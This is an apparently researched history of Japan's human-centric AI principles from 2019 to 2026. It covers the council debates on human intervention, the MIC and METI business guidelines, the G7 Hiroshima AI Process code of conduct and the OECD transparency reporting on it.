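# Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI and the guidelines that followed, 2019 to 2026

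## The Social Principles of 2019 and the strategy adopted with them

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI are a short statement of how the Japanese government wants society to take up artificial intelligence. The government adopted the three values and seven principles on 29 March 2019, without legal force. Ministries later built guidelines for business on them, Japan brought a similar approach to the G7 in 2023, and parliament passed a general law on AI in 2025. A practical question throughout is how far people still make the decisions when an organisation uses AI.

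The principles belong to a larger programme called Society 5.0, which envisions a human-centred society that uses AI, robotics and connected devices both for growth and to address social problems. It is numbered as the successor to the "information society", which counts as the fourth. The Cabinet Office's April 2019 slides, *「人間中心のＡＩ社会原則」及び「ＡＩ戦略2019(有識者提案)」について* (2019), list low birth rates, ageing and rural depopulation among those problems. The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* opens with the same concerns and adds rising public spending and a labour shortage, which makes automation look primarily like help. It calls AI a key technology to "rescue society" from such troubles.

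Fear of AI played a smaller part in Japan than in Europe or the United States. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, attributes the difference to religion and popular culture, arguing that Shinto and Buddhism draw no sharp line between people and things and that Japanese fiction tends to show robots as friends. This is a sweeping explanation, and the table of contrasts offered in support is weak evidence for it. The economic motive is easier to document.

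Ichikawa also says that the government paired this outlook with soft law, which is guidance that relies on voluntary compliance and carries no legal penalty. Officials can revise guidance faster than statutes, and Japanese companies mostly follow it because of their long-standing relations with government. Ichikawa acknowledges that guidelines often fail to reach small and medium-sized firms and that people with bad intentions ignore them. The OECD still lists the principles as active and non-binding in its database entry *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025).

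### How the text came about

A Review Council drafted the principles over eight sessions in 2018. The minutes of the eighth session, held on 13 December (Cabinet Office, *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録*, 2018), show Osamu Sudoh, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, as chair and Hiroaki Kitano, the head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, as vice-chair. *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision* (Maruyama, 2023) applied quantitative text analysis to the minutes of all eight sessions, examining their topics session by session to reconstruct how the principles developed. This method is better at showing when a theme came up than whose view of it prevailed. The data also end in 2018, before the public consultation and before the session at which members settled the question of human intervention.

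That session was held by a new body, the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, which replaced the Review Council on 15 February 2019. Sudoh and Kitano led it again, and the government placed it beneath a committee of ministers so that the result could become the position of the whole government. Most of its 25 members came from universities, public research institutes and companies, including Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and NTT Data. The others included a lawyer, a director of the Japan Medical Association and the secretary general of a study group on technology for the elderly. Kitano had also led a task force on AI for Keidanren, the main business federation, and several people sat on both the task force and the council. His remarks on the Keidanren paper, in the minutes of 28 February, the Cabinet Office's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録* (2019), give a fair idea of the mood. He said that anyone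 who starts from AI's drawbacks, such as the threat to privacy, will only hear that Japan should then stop using it.

The public consultation ran from 15 January to 14 February 2019 and drew 115 comments, 92 of them from ten organisations, according to the official summary with draft replies, the Cabinet Office's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する対応（案）* (2019). The draft required that people be able to obtain an explanation of an AI system appropriate to the situation. The BSA, an alliance of software companies, found this too prescriptive and wanted a weaker duty to assess what level of explanation would be suitable. The secretariat kept the requirement and proposed extra wording about the system's use. On 28 February Kitano called the passage very important for accountability, and Koichi Hori, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, argued against disturbing its logic, in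 which explanation produces trust. The only change Hori supported was adding "use" to "situation". Under the adopted text, which is close to Hori's proposal, explanations should depend on the application and the situation, and should cover when AI is in use, how its operators obtain and use data, and how they ensure appropriate results.

The BSA therefore gained some flexibility but did not get its main point accepted. It did better on privacy, where the Council adopted its comment that not all AI increases the risk to personal data. The BSA also asked the government to open its own non-confidential data, but this request failed after members objected that the secretariat's wording would commit the state to opening all the data it held.

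### Three values, seven principles and no definition

The first value is dignity. The Council wanted a society that uses AI as a tool, without depending on it too heavily or using it to control people's behaviour for the sake of efficiency. The second, diversity and inclusion, means that people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being. The third, sustainability, covers social disparities as well as the environment. The Council wrote that to realise these values, Japan must become an "AI-Ready Society", one that has changed its education, institutions and industry so that it can use AI well and safely. The seven principles are the basic rules for such a society.

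| Principle | Main demand |
|---|---|
| Human-centric | No infringement of constitutional or international human rights; people decide how to use AI; systems easy enough that nobody is left behind |
| Education and literacy | Equal access to the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, from early childhood to old age |
| Privacy protection | Care in proportion to the sensitivity of the data; a real say for individuals in managing their own data |
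| Ensuring security | Assessment and reduction of risks; no reliance on one AI or a few |
| Fair competition | No unfair data collection or abuse of dominance by countries or companies that hold most AI resources |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | No unjustified discrimination; explanations suited to the case; mechanisms that secure trust in AI, data and algorithms |
| Innovation | Cooperation across borders and sectors; shared data and computing; reform of rules that stand in the way |

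The secretariat compared this list with the European Union's draft ethics guidelines of December 2018 and found them largely similar. The European draft had no counterpart to the principles of fair competition and innovation, and officials suggested presenting these as Japan's own contribution. Ministries later regrouped the seven principles under ten headings for business.

The text does not define AI. Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN recalled on 28 February that an earlier draft had centred on systems that learn from data and change themselves. Members had objected that this left out programs like the Go player AlphaGo, which can improve by playing against themselves. The Council then treated AI as "highly complex information systems in general". Five respondents to the consultation, including Fujitsu and the Japanese Bankers Association, found this too broad. A legal research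 institute substituted the phrase for "AI" in the passage on sustainability and reported that the sentence no longer made sense.

Shinichi Urakawa of the insurer Sompo Japan Nipponkoa suggested borrowing from the European definition, which is based on intelligent behaviour. The Council kept its own wording, reasoning that "intelligent" is itself vague and that AI is usually part of a larger information system, so principles for one will in practice apply to the other. Kitano added that the difference between the two would disappear once almost every advanced system contained some AI. The choice has kept the text from ageing. It also leaves companies unable to tell whether a given product falls under the principles, though this does little harm because the document carries no penalties.

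### Who decides

Under the human-centric principle, the Council wrote that people using AI "must judge and decide for themselves how to use it". It assigned responsibility for the consequences to the "appropriate stakeholders" in development, delivery and use, "depending on the nature of the problem". Developers, suppliers and users may all be responsible, but the Council did not specify each group's share.

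As worded, the clause requires people to decide how to use AI, but it does not require a person to review each result. A hospital that chose to let a program read scans without a doctor would satisfy the clause, because the hospital would have judged and decided for itself.

This was deliberate. JEITA, the electronics industry's association, had proposed in the consultation that designers leave room for people to intervene, as a check on excessive automation. The secretariat drafted a sentence saying so, and an official pointed to the stop button in the European guidelines as a model. On 28 February the members rejected the sentence. Kitano argued that if a system's quality is assured and exceeds human judgement, requiring a person in between means accepting lower quality and, in some cases, deaths. Hori cited research on avoiding aircraft collisions, in which AI mostly does better than people.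 Nakagawa thought Europeans saw AI as a tool under complete human control, while the Council had in mind an environment in which people and AI work together towards a good result. The medical association's representative feared that the sentence would be a step back from the earlier discussions. Kitano had briefly suggested a separate item on designs that allow intervention in some circumstances, but in the end restored the original text.

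The argument is strong for collision avoidance, where seconds count and anyone can see whether the aircraft missed each other. It is much weaker for hiring or lending, because there is no agreed measure of the right answer and the person turned down may want a human to look again. Nakagawa had mentioned AI in recruitment earlier in the session, in another context, but nobody brought it into this debate. The Council did ask, more generally, for education and other mechanisms to keep people from depending too much on AI or using it to manipulate other people's decisions.

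### The part left to developers and operators

The seven principles, set out in section 4.1, address society at large, "especially state legislative and administrative bodies". The Council planned a second layer, the "R&D and Utilization Principles", for the people who build and run AI systems, but wrote only two paragraphs about it, in section 4.2. It wrote that developers and operators should draw up their own principles, based on the values and the seven principles, and comply with them. Since many countries and companies were working on such rules at the time, the Council hoped for a quick international consensus in a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework".

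An engineer could learn from the document that explanations should suit the case, but not who had to give an explanation to whom, at what stage, or in how much detail. Companies noticed this during the consultation. IBM Japan asked for guidelines that firms could use as a benchmark for security, and the Cabinet Office answered that government, companies and associations should look into it later. IBM Japan also asked how the state would deal with suppliers of unsafe AI, and JEITA proposed defined levels of compliance for developers and users. The draft replies referred both points to the AI strategy then in preparation. Two ministries ended up doing most of the practical work. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) issued guidelines in 2019, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued its own in 2021 and 2022.

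### AI Strategy 2019

The strategy followed on 11 June 2019. It was the government's second, after one of March 2017, and it mattered more than the principles in one respect, because it gave ministries tasks with deadlines. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2019* (2019) states the three values near the beginning and undertakes in one sentence to respect them. The opening chapter does not go through the seven principles one by one, but it calls on the private sector to "comply with the Social Principles of AI", which is more than the principles had asked of companies. The strategy defines AI as "a system that realizes an intelligent function", so within three months the government had returned to the kind of definition that the Council had avoided in the principles.

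Concern about Japanese industry recurs throughout the strategy. An hour's work in Japan yielded $47.5 in 2017, against $72.0 in the United States and $69.8 in Germany, and the government calculated that catching up within about ten years would take productivity growth of over 6 per cent a year. The strategy has some fifteen pages on education and about one on ethics. The next strategy, of April 2022, also gave little space to such questions. Ichikawa found that 2.5 per cent of its sentences concerned AI governance, against 24 per cent in the British strategy and 65 per cent in the EU's white paper of 2020. The comparison with the white paper is uneven, because the European Commission wrote it partly to prepare regulation, but the gap with the British strategy is still large.

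On education the strategy is exact. The government set these yearly targets, to be reached by 2025:

- basic literacy in mathematics, data science and AI for all high-school graduates, about 1 million people;
- introductory competence for all graduates of universities and colleges of technology, about 500,000, whatever their subject;
- the ability to apply AI in their own field for about 250,000 of those graduates;
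- about 2,000 experts, of whom about 100 should be top class;
- training for about 1 million working adults.

Officials reached some of these numbers by rough arithmetic. For working adults, they took a quarter of a workforce of 60 million, subtracted the 5 million new graduates expected over the coming decade, and divided the remaining 10 million by ten. They based the figure of 2,000 experts on the roughly 6,000 large companies, and the figure of 100 on the roughly 500 industries. As intermediate steps, ministries were to start certifying university courses in fiscal 2020, open introductory certified courses to every student by fiscal 2022, and bring at least one outside computing specialist into each high school by fiscal 2024.

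In the report that founded the certification scheme for education programmes in mathematics, data science and AI, the Cabinet Office cited the principle of education and literacy and the strategy's targets as its basis. The scheme has grown quickly. METI's overview, *数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定制度* (2024), put the capacity of certified programmes in August 2024 at about 500,000 students a year at the literacy level and 190,000 at the applied level. METI's *数理・データサイエンス・AI教育プログラム認定制度* (2025) put the August 2025 figures at about 550,000 and 250,000, against targets of 500,000 and 250,000. The education ministry still used the August 2025 count for the literacy level in a March 2026 slide, MEXT (2026).

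The universities reached both targets on time by the ministries' count, which covers students who could take a certified course. But the aim in 2019 was for students to acquire the skill, and a university could offer a place to every first-year student and have only half of them take the course. The count also leaves out high-school graduates, working adults and the 2,000 experts.

The government also wanted students and working people to receive a broader liberal education, including enough critical thinking that they would not accept the output of AI "at face value". This was the only one of its three objectives for universities, colleges and working adults that had no numerical target.

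## The first practical guidelines: MIC in 2019 and METI in 2021–2022

MIC began work on AI guidelines three years before the Council finished the Social Principles. At a meeting of the G7's information and communications technology ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016, the Japanese minister, Sanae Takaichi, proposed that the G7 lead an international discussion of guidelines for AI research and development. Tsuchiya (2018), a ministry official, reports in *Towards AI Network Society* that Takaichi asked for a "non-regulatory and non-binding" framework, that delegates had received a tentative list of eight principles beforehand, and that the other countries agreed.

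In the same year MIC set up an advisory group of experts, the Conference toward AI Network Society. Its Draft AI R&D Guidelines of July 2017 set out nine principles for developers: collaboration between systems, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. The text remained a draft because MIC intended it for discussion at the G7 and the OECD. The Conference also wanted to avoid overburdening developers, so under four of the nine principles they need only "pay attention" to a property such as controllability or security.

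### MIC's guidelines for using AI

The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) explain that a system's outputs, and even its program, may keep changing as it learns in use. Users therefore have to watch for things that no developer could have dealt with before release. Developers also stay involved, since they often update or retrain a system after handing it over.

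The Conference toward AI Network Society finished the AI Utilization Guidelines in August 2019. It offered them as practical guidance for companies that were writing their own principles, as the Social Principles had asked. Its *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) divides users into AI service providers, business users and consumer users, and adds developers, data providers and third parties. In the 2018 draft's example of a driverless taxi, the carmaker is the developer, the taxi company is a service provider, the passenger is an end user and a pedestrian is a third party. The draft also had a class of "indirect users", such as a patient whose doctor consults an AI service or a loan applicant. The 2019 classification omits this class, which leaves these people among the third parties, although the system's output may affect them more than anyone else.

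The guidelines contain ten principles:

- proper utilisation: use within a proper scope, with a proper division of roles between people and AI;
- data quality: attention to the data from which a system learns;
- collaboration: attention to risks that grow when systems are connected;
- safety: no harm to life, body or property;
- security: reasonable protection against attack;
- privacy: respect for the privacy of users and others;
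- human dignity and individual autonomy: attention, among other things, to AI that manipulates decisions or emotions;
- fairness: attention to bias and unfair discrimination;
- transparency: inputs and outputs that people can verify and judgements that someone can explain, with no duty to disclose source code or training data;
- accountability: explanations for those affected and, where needed, compensation.

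The Conference went further than the Social Principles on when a person should step in. Its 2018 draft suggested that people should decide whether and how to use an AI's judgement where this is necessary and possible, as in medical care. It proposed four considerations for judging when intervention is necessary: the rights, interests and wishes of the people affected; how reliable the AI is compared with a person; the time available for a human judgement; and the ability users can be expected to have.

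By these considerations, human intervention matters far more in lending than in avoiding aircraft collisions, a difference the Council had not addressed in February 2019. The considerations can conflict, as when a program reads scans better than a doctor but the patient wants a doctor. The Conference did not say which should then prevail, but in August 2019 it still kept human intervention as a point to consider under both proper utilisation and fairness. For self-driving cars, it asked companies to share the conditions under which control passes from the AI to a person.

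Little is known about the guidelines' effect. The OECD's database entry *AI Utilisation Guidelines*, last updated in September 2022, records no evaluation. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) reviewed both of its guidelines in *AI開発ガイドライン及びAI利活用ガイドラインに関するレビュー* (2022). It noted that many newer guidelines had appeared in Japan and abroad, and that some of the companies and other parties it had heard from were already doing good work beyond the scope of its own guidelines. But companies that agree to describe their AI ethics to a ministry are unlikely to be typical.

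### METI's management cycle

METI focused on governance within companies. It published *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.0* on 9 July 2021 and replaced it with Ver. 1.1 on 28 January 2022. A working group of six prepared the text: a legal scholar as chair, three practising lawyers, a manager from NEC and a partner in an audit firm. The guidelines address companies that develop or operate AI systems and companies that supply data for them. Unlike the Council, the working group defined its subject, limiting it to systems built with machine learning. It added that companies should consult the text as necessary for other software that could replace human decisions in ways users cannot easily see.

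The core of METI's *AI原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0* (2021) is a set of 14 action targets, or 21 counting their subdivisions. METI wanted every company whose AI could do a certain amount of harm to pursue them, though no law requires it. It arranged the targets along a cycle it calls agile governance. METI reasoned that technology and public expectations change too quickly for fixed procedures, so companies have to keep revising their goals as well as their methods.

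| Step | Action targets |
|---|---|
| 1. Analyse conditions and risks | Understand the benefits and harms of the AI system (1-1); find out how far society accepts it (1-2); assess the company's own experience and skills (1-3) |
| 2. Set goals | Consider adopting AI governance goals, such as an AI policy, in line with the Social Principles (2-1) |
| 3. Design the management system | Find and deal with gaps between goals and practice (3-1); train staff (3-2); share information between companies and departments (3-3); prevent incidents and respond early (3-4) |
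| 4. Implement it | Keep records that allow the company to explain its management system (4-1); monitor each AI system in operation (4-2); consider publishing information on AI governance (4-3) |
| 5. Evaluate it | Have independent people check whether the management system works (5-1); consider asking outsiders for their opinion (5-2) |
| 6. Analyse conditions and risks again | Repeat targets 1-1 to 1-3 in good time (6-1) |

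All seven subdivisions belong to the third step. Under target 3-1, companies should use any standard gap analysis their industry has, tell users about possible gaps, and get data only from suppliers who describe how they collected and labelled it. Under 3-3, they should know what information companies currently share and routinely collect news of rules and incidents. Under 3-4, they should divide the burden of dealing with uncertainty among the companies involved, and consider writing and rehearsing a plan for incidents.

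The cycle contains two loops. In one, a company that misses its goals redesigns its management system. In the other, it finds that its circumstances have changed and may have to revise the goals. A company may skip four of the actions if it can explain why. If its AI could do only minor harm, it may skip assessing its skills (1-3) and setting goals (2-1). Any company may decide against publication (4-3) or seeking outside opinions (5-2).

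METI illustrated each target with invented companies. One example for target 3-1 is a company with many business units that appoints an AI governance officer to head an AI Ethics Review Committee, whose members do not work on the project under review. The committee turns the company's AI policy into a list of questions, drawing on industry practice and a checklist in METI's Appendix 2, and refines the list on real projects. For each project, it looks for gaps between the policy and the system, estimates the harm each gap could cause, and decides whether that harm is reasonably acceptable. If it is not, the committee advises the project staff to reconsider how they build or offer the system. The staff report back, and if the officer doubts their answer, he or she raises it with the manager responsible for the project. Every project must go through this review because the company does not yet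 have the experience to know which ones could safely skip it.

METI did not specify this company's product. If it were a program to screen loan applications, the committee would use the checklist to ask whether similar programs had treated some groups unfairly, whether the developers had chosen a measure of fairness, and whether they had avoided training data that entrenches discrimination, even if the data then reflected the real world less closely. The developers could also change one attribute of an applicant at a time and see how much the result changed. If an applicant's home district changed it a good deal, the committee would have found a gap, and would then have to judge whether the harm was acceptable given its severity, scope and frequency.

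METI offered no threshold for that judgement and cited research by Fujitsu in which ideas of a fair loan decision differed between Japan, the United States and Britain. It also warned companies against stopping a project just because they found a gap. In the example, the review is compulsory, but the committee only gives advice, and METI did not say what happens if the project staff reject that advice.

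The checklist's items on human decisions come close to the sentence the Council had rejected. Developers are meant to consider whether people need to be able to take back control to prevent harm or improve fairness. Other questions cover letting users suspend the system, switching to a process without AI when something goes wrong, and designing the system so that users don't depend on it too heavily. Under a matching item, the operator is meant to understand these options and offer them to users. But METI classed the whole checklist as reference material, so a company could meet all 14 targets without adopting any of it.

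Version 1.1 changed little and kept the six steps and the 14 targets. METI had invited comments on version 1.0 from 9 July to 15 September 2021 and received 12. It grouped many of its replies under clarity, concreteness and coverage, according to its *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2022). The clearest difference is that METI added the words "as a business" to the definitions of developer, operator and data provider. This seems to exclude, for example, a hobbyist who gives a model away.

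### The case against binding rules

On the day it released version 1.0 of its guidelines, METI also published *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), an updated version of a January report by the expert group that oversaw the work. The group argued that law cannot keep up with the speed and complexity of AI and that detailed rules can hinder innovation, so the state should set goals and let companies decide how to reach them. The Social Principles already supplied the goals, but an industry group that tried to turn such principles into in-house rules had found that it needed intermediate guidance. The experts wanted this guidance to be voluntary and judged binding requirements across all sectors "unnecessary at the moment".

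They did not object to every binding rule. For cars and health care, they preferred to leave the matter to the existing regulators. One of their examples concerns who makes medical decisions. Japanese law reserves medical practice for doctors, and the health ministry stated in December 2018 that doctors remain responsible for the final judgement when a program supports diagnosis or treatment. A hospital that let a program read scans without a doctor might satisfy the Social Principles, but it would conflict with this law.

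The conclusion about cross-sector rules rests on two stated grounds, industry opinion and the improvement of consumer literacy. For industry opinion, the group relied heavily on comments that companies and trade associations had sent to the European Commission in 2020. These businesses would have to bear the cost of regulation, and their views were more mixed than the conclusion suggests. Many accepted binding rules for high-risk uses in theory, provided the scope was carefully defined, and they were generally favourable to rules on identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. No one favoured binding rules for every use of AI. The comments are therefore good evidence against the broadest option, but not against rules for high-risk uses, which were the core of the Commission's proposal of April 2021.

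The second ground, a handbook on AI that the Consumer Affairs Agency published in July 2020, is weaker still. In a European consumer survey that the group cited, 21 per cent of respondents had not heard of AI or did not understand its uses, and 43 per cent felt that consumers received too little information. The group wrote that better literacy alone would not solve these problems, because consumers depend on companies to inform them. Two of its 19 members came from consumer organisations.

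The experts' stronger argument was that the technology has varied uses. Face recognition that unlocks a phone poses very different risks from face recognition in street cameras, but a rule aimed at the technology would cover both. They could also point out that no government had yet adopted binding rules for AI in general, and that 14 EU member states had recently asked for soft law. These were reasonable grounds for waiting in 2021, but they do not explain why a company would act voluntarily.

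A company that follows METI's cycle must pay for logs, training, monitoring and reviewers, while much of the benefit may go to people who are not its customers, such as a rejected applicant. The first commenter in METI's summary of the consultation asked what a firm gains by following a non-binding text or loses by ignoring it, and warned that without such incentives nobody might consult it. METI replied that risks vary too much for binding rules across sectors, and that managing them is important for society to get the most out of AI. JEITA, the electronics industry's association, supported the guidelines, but its *「AI 原則実践のためのガバナンス・ガイドライン ver. 1.0」に関する意見* (2021) also asked for incentives to apply them and help for small firms and start-ups.

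The expert group had conceded that the incentive might be too weak. It suggested publicity or extra points in government procurement for companies that respect the principles. It also suggested a survey of whether anyone used the guidelines. METI hoped that business partners would refer to them when dealing with each other, and reported that some European investors had begun to ask Japanese companies about AI governance. In another of METI's hypothetical cases, a company that develops AI for clients discovers an operational risk late in a project and has to bear part of the cost of the redesign. It then moves its gap analysis to an early stage and finds negotiations easier. This commercial motive is believable, but a hypothetical case is not evidence of how common it is.

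Such pressures work best on listed companies and on suppliers with demanding customers, but they do little for a person harmed by a system that someone else bought. METI could not count on the fear of lawsuits either, since its experts repeated a warning that victims may go without compensation when nobody can tell whose negligence caused the damage. Ichikawa nevertheless sees the 2022 guidelines as the point when Japan confirmed its soft-law approach.

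### Overlapping texts

METI's experts described MIC's guidelines as a "commentary approach", which explains what to bear in mind under each principle in turn. They thought companies would find it hard to work out from such lists how to organise themselves, and that firms new to AI might feel obliged to deal with every item. METI's alternative sets out who should report to whom, what to record and when to carry out reviews. This is more useful to a manager, but less useful to someone who wants to know what fairness requires in a given case. METI's guidelines also include a long list, the 43 questions in Appendix 2, nearly all of which come with several examples.

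By early 2022, a company that wanted to follow official guidance had the Social Principles, two MIC texts and METI's guidelines to read. METI called its own text "guidelines of guidelines" and referred readers to separate guidance on contracts, privacy, plant safety and the quality of machine learning. The two ministries also used different names for the companies they addressed. A bank that buys a loan-screening program and runs it for its own decisions is a business user under MIC's scheme. Under METI's, it is an operator and has nearly all the action targets to meet. If it has no responsibility for running or maintaining the program, however, METI classes it as a user, outside the target group. A small firm without a legal department may have nobody to ask about such distinctions. The two ministries merged their guidelines into a single text in 2024.

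## The Hiroshima AI Process: Japan's approach taken to the G7

At the end of the Social Principles, the Council wrote that Japan should share them with the world and lead international discussion towards a consensus. The government soon had an opportunity to do this, because Japan held the G20 presidency in 2019. In June the G20's trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba and agreed on non-binding AI principles, which the leaders welcomed at the Osaka summit three weeks later. The ministers drew the text from a recommendation that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy market economies, had adopted in May.

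The G20 principles cover much the same ground as the Social Principles, including human rights, transparency, security and accountability, but are more explicit about human decisions. The ministers asked those who build and run AI to adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", as appropriate to the context. The Council had rejected a similar sentence in February. The G20 wording leaves room for Kitano's objection, since the context may favour leaving a decision to the machine. But the Japanese government had now agreed to an international text that lists human control as a safeguard.

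### From the Hiroshima summit to the policy framework

Japan next chaired the G7 in 2023. MIC had proposed common guidelines for AI development at the G7 in 2016. Now the rapid spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content on request, had made the subject urgent for heads of government. They launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May. MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026) list the steps that followed, including a ministerial meeting in September and a meeting with outside participants in Kyoto in October.

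On 30 October 2023, G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, and wrote of "keeping humankind at the center" (G7, 2023). Their digital ministers adopted the complete Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December, and the leaders then endorsed it. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe it in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* as the first policy package of its kind that G7 leaders had agreed on.

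Besides an OECD report on generative AI and plans for joint projects, the framework contains three sets of rules:

- The guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI systems are eleven short statements. "Advanced AI systems" is the G7's term for the most capable generative AI and foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.
- The code of conduct turns the same eleven points into actions and explains each in more detail.
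- The guiding principles for all AI actors extend the eleven points, as far as they apply, to everyone who develops, supplies or uses such systems. They add a twelfth on responsible use, which includes improving digital literacy.

The voluntary form suited Japan, but the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offered its actions as guidance to follow while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" approaches, including regulation. It also allowed each jurisdiction to implement the actions in its own way. The European Union, which takes part in the G7, reached political agreement on its binding AI Act a week after the ministers adopted the framework. Japan had won agreement on a common voluntary text, but the G7 had not endorsed the view of METI's experts that such texts were enough for the time being.

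### The eleven actions

| Subject | What the G7 asks of developers |
|---|---|
| Testing before and after release (actions 1 and 2) | Look for risks at several checkpoints, using internal and independent tests such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses; after release, watch for incidents and misuse |
| Disclosure (3) | Publish a report on every significant new release, with test results, limitations and suitable uses |
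| Incident reporting (4) | Share information on incidents, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with other companies, governments, civil society and researchers |
| Governance (5) | Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk, and train staff in them |
| Security (6) | Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from outsiders and disloyal staff |
| Content labelling (7) | Use watermarks or similar techniques, where technically feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content |
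| Research and public benefit (8 and 9) | Give priority to research on safety, and to systems that help with problems such as climate change and health |
| Standards and data (10 and 11) | Support international technical standards; manage data quality; protect personal data and intellectual property |

None of the eleven actions concerns human oversight. The G7 listed "human-centricity" among the values organisations should respect and mentioned "human-centric AI" under the ninth action, but defined neither term. The closest to a practical requirement is the third action, under which developers should publish information clear enough for users to interpret a system's output. This would help a doctor or loan officer who reviews the output, but it does not require anyone to review it.

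The omission is partly a matter of scope, because a company that trains a general model cannot know whether a bank will later use it to draft letters or to refuse loans. However, the G7 wanted organisations to apply the actions to deployment and use as well, where relevant. It also described the code as building on the OECD principles, which contain the clause on human determination, although a company can carry out all eleven actions without considering that clause. The G7's concerns about control were about the model itself. It wanted developers to pay attention to whether a system could operate physical equipment, make copies of itself or train other models.

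These risks are among the code's clearest additions to the Social Principles. Others are the use of AI to help make biological or nuclear weapons, attacks on computer systems, the theft of model weights, watermarks and copyright. Most of the broader values carry over from 2019, including human rights, privacy, fairness, security, transparency and education. The code leaves out fair competition and contains nothing on market power, though few companies can afford to build the most advanced systems.

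The code also addresses developers directly, whereas the Council had only hoped for a quick international consensus on rules for them. That consensus took more than four years and covers only the most advanced systems.

### The reporting framework

The G7 promised in the code to develop tools for monitoring whether organisations apply it. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, ministers meeting in Trento asked the OECD to design these tools. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it that summer with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the finished version, the reporting framework, in February 2025. Companies helped design it. An NTT manager writes in the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) that the telecommunications group joined the OECD's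 task force, and NTT was later among the first to submit a report.

Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI systems may take part if it is based in a member country of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation. The OECD defines such systems broadly enough that both Google and a preparatory school in South Korea have submitted reports. The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections: identifying risks, managing risks and security, transparency, governance and incidents, content labelling, safety research, and wider human interests. Organisations could answer at any length and choose whether to describe one model or the whole company.

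The OECD publishes the answers in full on its website. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge and to report again at least every 12 months. Staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The only penalty is removal from the OECD's list of participants, which the OECD may impose on an organisation for giving false information, acting contrary to its report or failing to report on time.

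The report from Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that builds AI chips and a Japanese language model called PLaMo, gives prospective customers useful information, some of it unflattering. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company states that it has an AI governance team under its board, requires security tests for its products and offers no rewards to outsiders who report flaws. It discloses test results only when a contract requires it. It reported no incidents with advanced AI systems, was still considering tests for bias, and had published information on the data behind one of its models.

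The company's answers on red-teaming, though, are hard to reconcile. In the first section it writes that it is "considering implementing" such tests for its language models, and in the second that it conducts them "as necessary", so it is unclear whether anyone had red-teamed PLaMo. The answers also don't address when a person should check the model's output, because none of the questions covers this. The one question that mentions "human-centric AI" is about the UN's development goals, and Preferred Networks answered it by describing its work on energy-efficient computing.

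### What the first reports contained

In its September 2025 paper *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD analysed the first 20 submissions. Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, shows that larger technology firms paid more attention to society-wide risks and used more advanced evaluations. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds of dangerous ability at which extra safeguards apply. Companies that sell to consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses, such as Preferred Networks, mostly disclosed information through contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted watermarks or similar techniques. Several participants found that filling in the questionnaire had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives.

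These findings describe what 20 volunteers chose to write about themselves. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), a group centred on two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, were more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. They reviewed the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found most answers high-level and difficult to verify. Organisations often did not separate what they already did from what they planned, and they described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results.

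A report's length was a poor guide to its substance. Reports ranged from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, according to the annex by Bogen and colleagues. The second longest, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, which marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Some leading model developers mainly linked to documents they had already published. Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail, even though they have the staff to give more.

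### Participation and the revision of 2026

By March 2026, 25 organisations had reported, nine of them Japanese. MIC counted 65 members in the Friends Group, which is made up of countries and regions that support the process. Senegal, Peru and Morocco had joined since January. The Partners' Community, made up of companies and international organisations that help Friends Group members, had 38 members. The Friends Group held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March.

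On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire. It now distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, and is meant to be easier for small firms. Several questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. For instance, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* lets an organisation tick a box if it has defined extra safeguards for dangerous levels of capability. The boxes make answers easier to count but not easier to verify.

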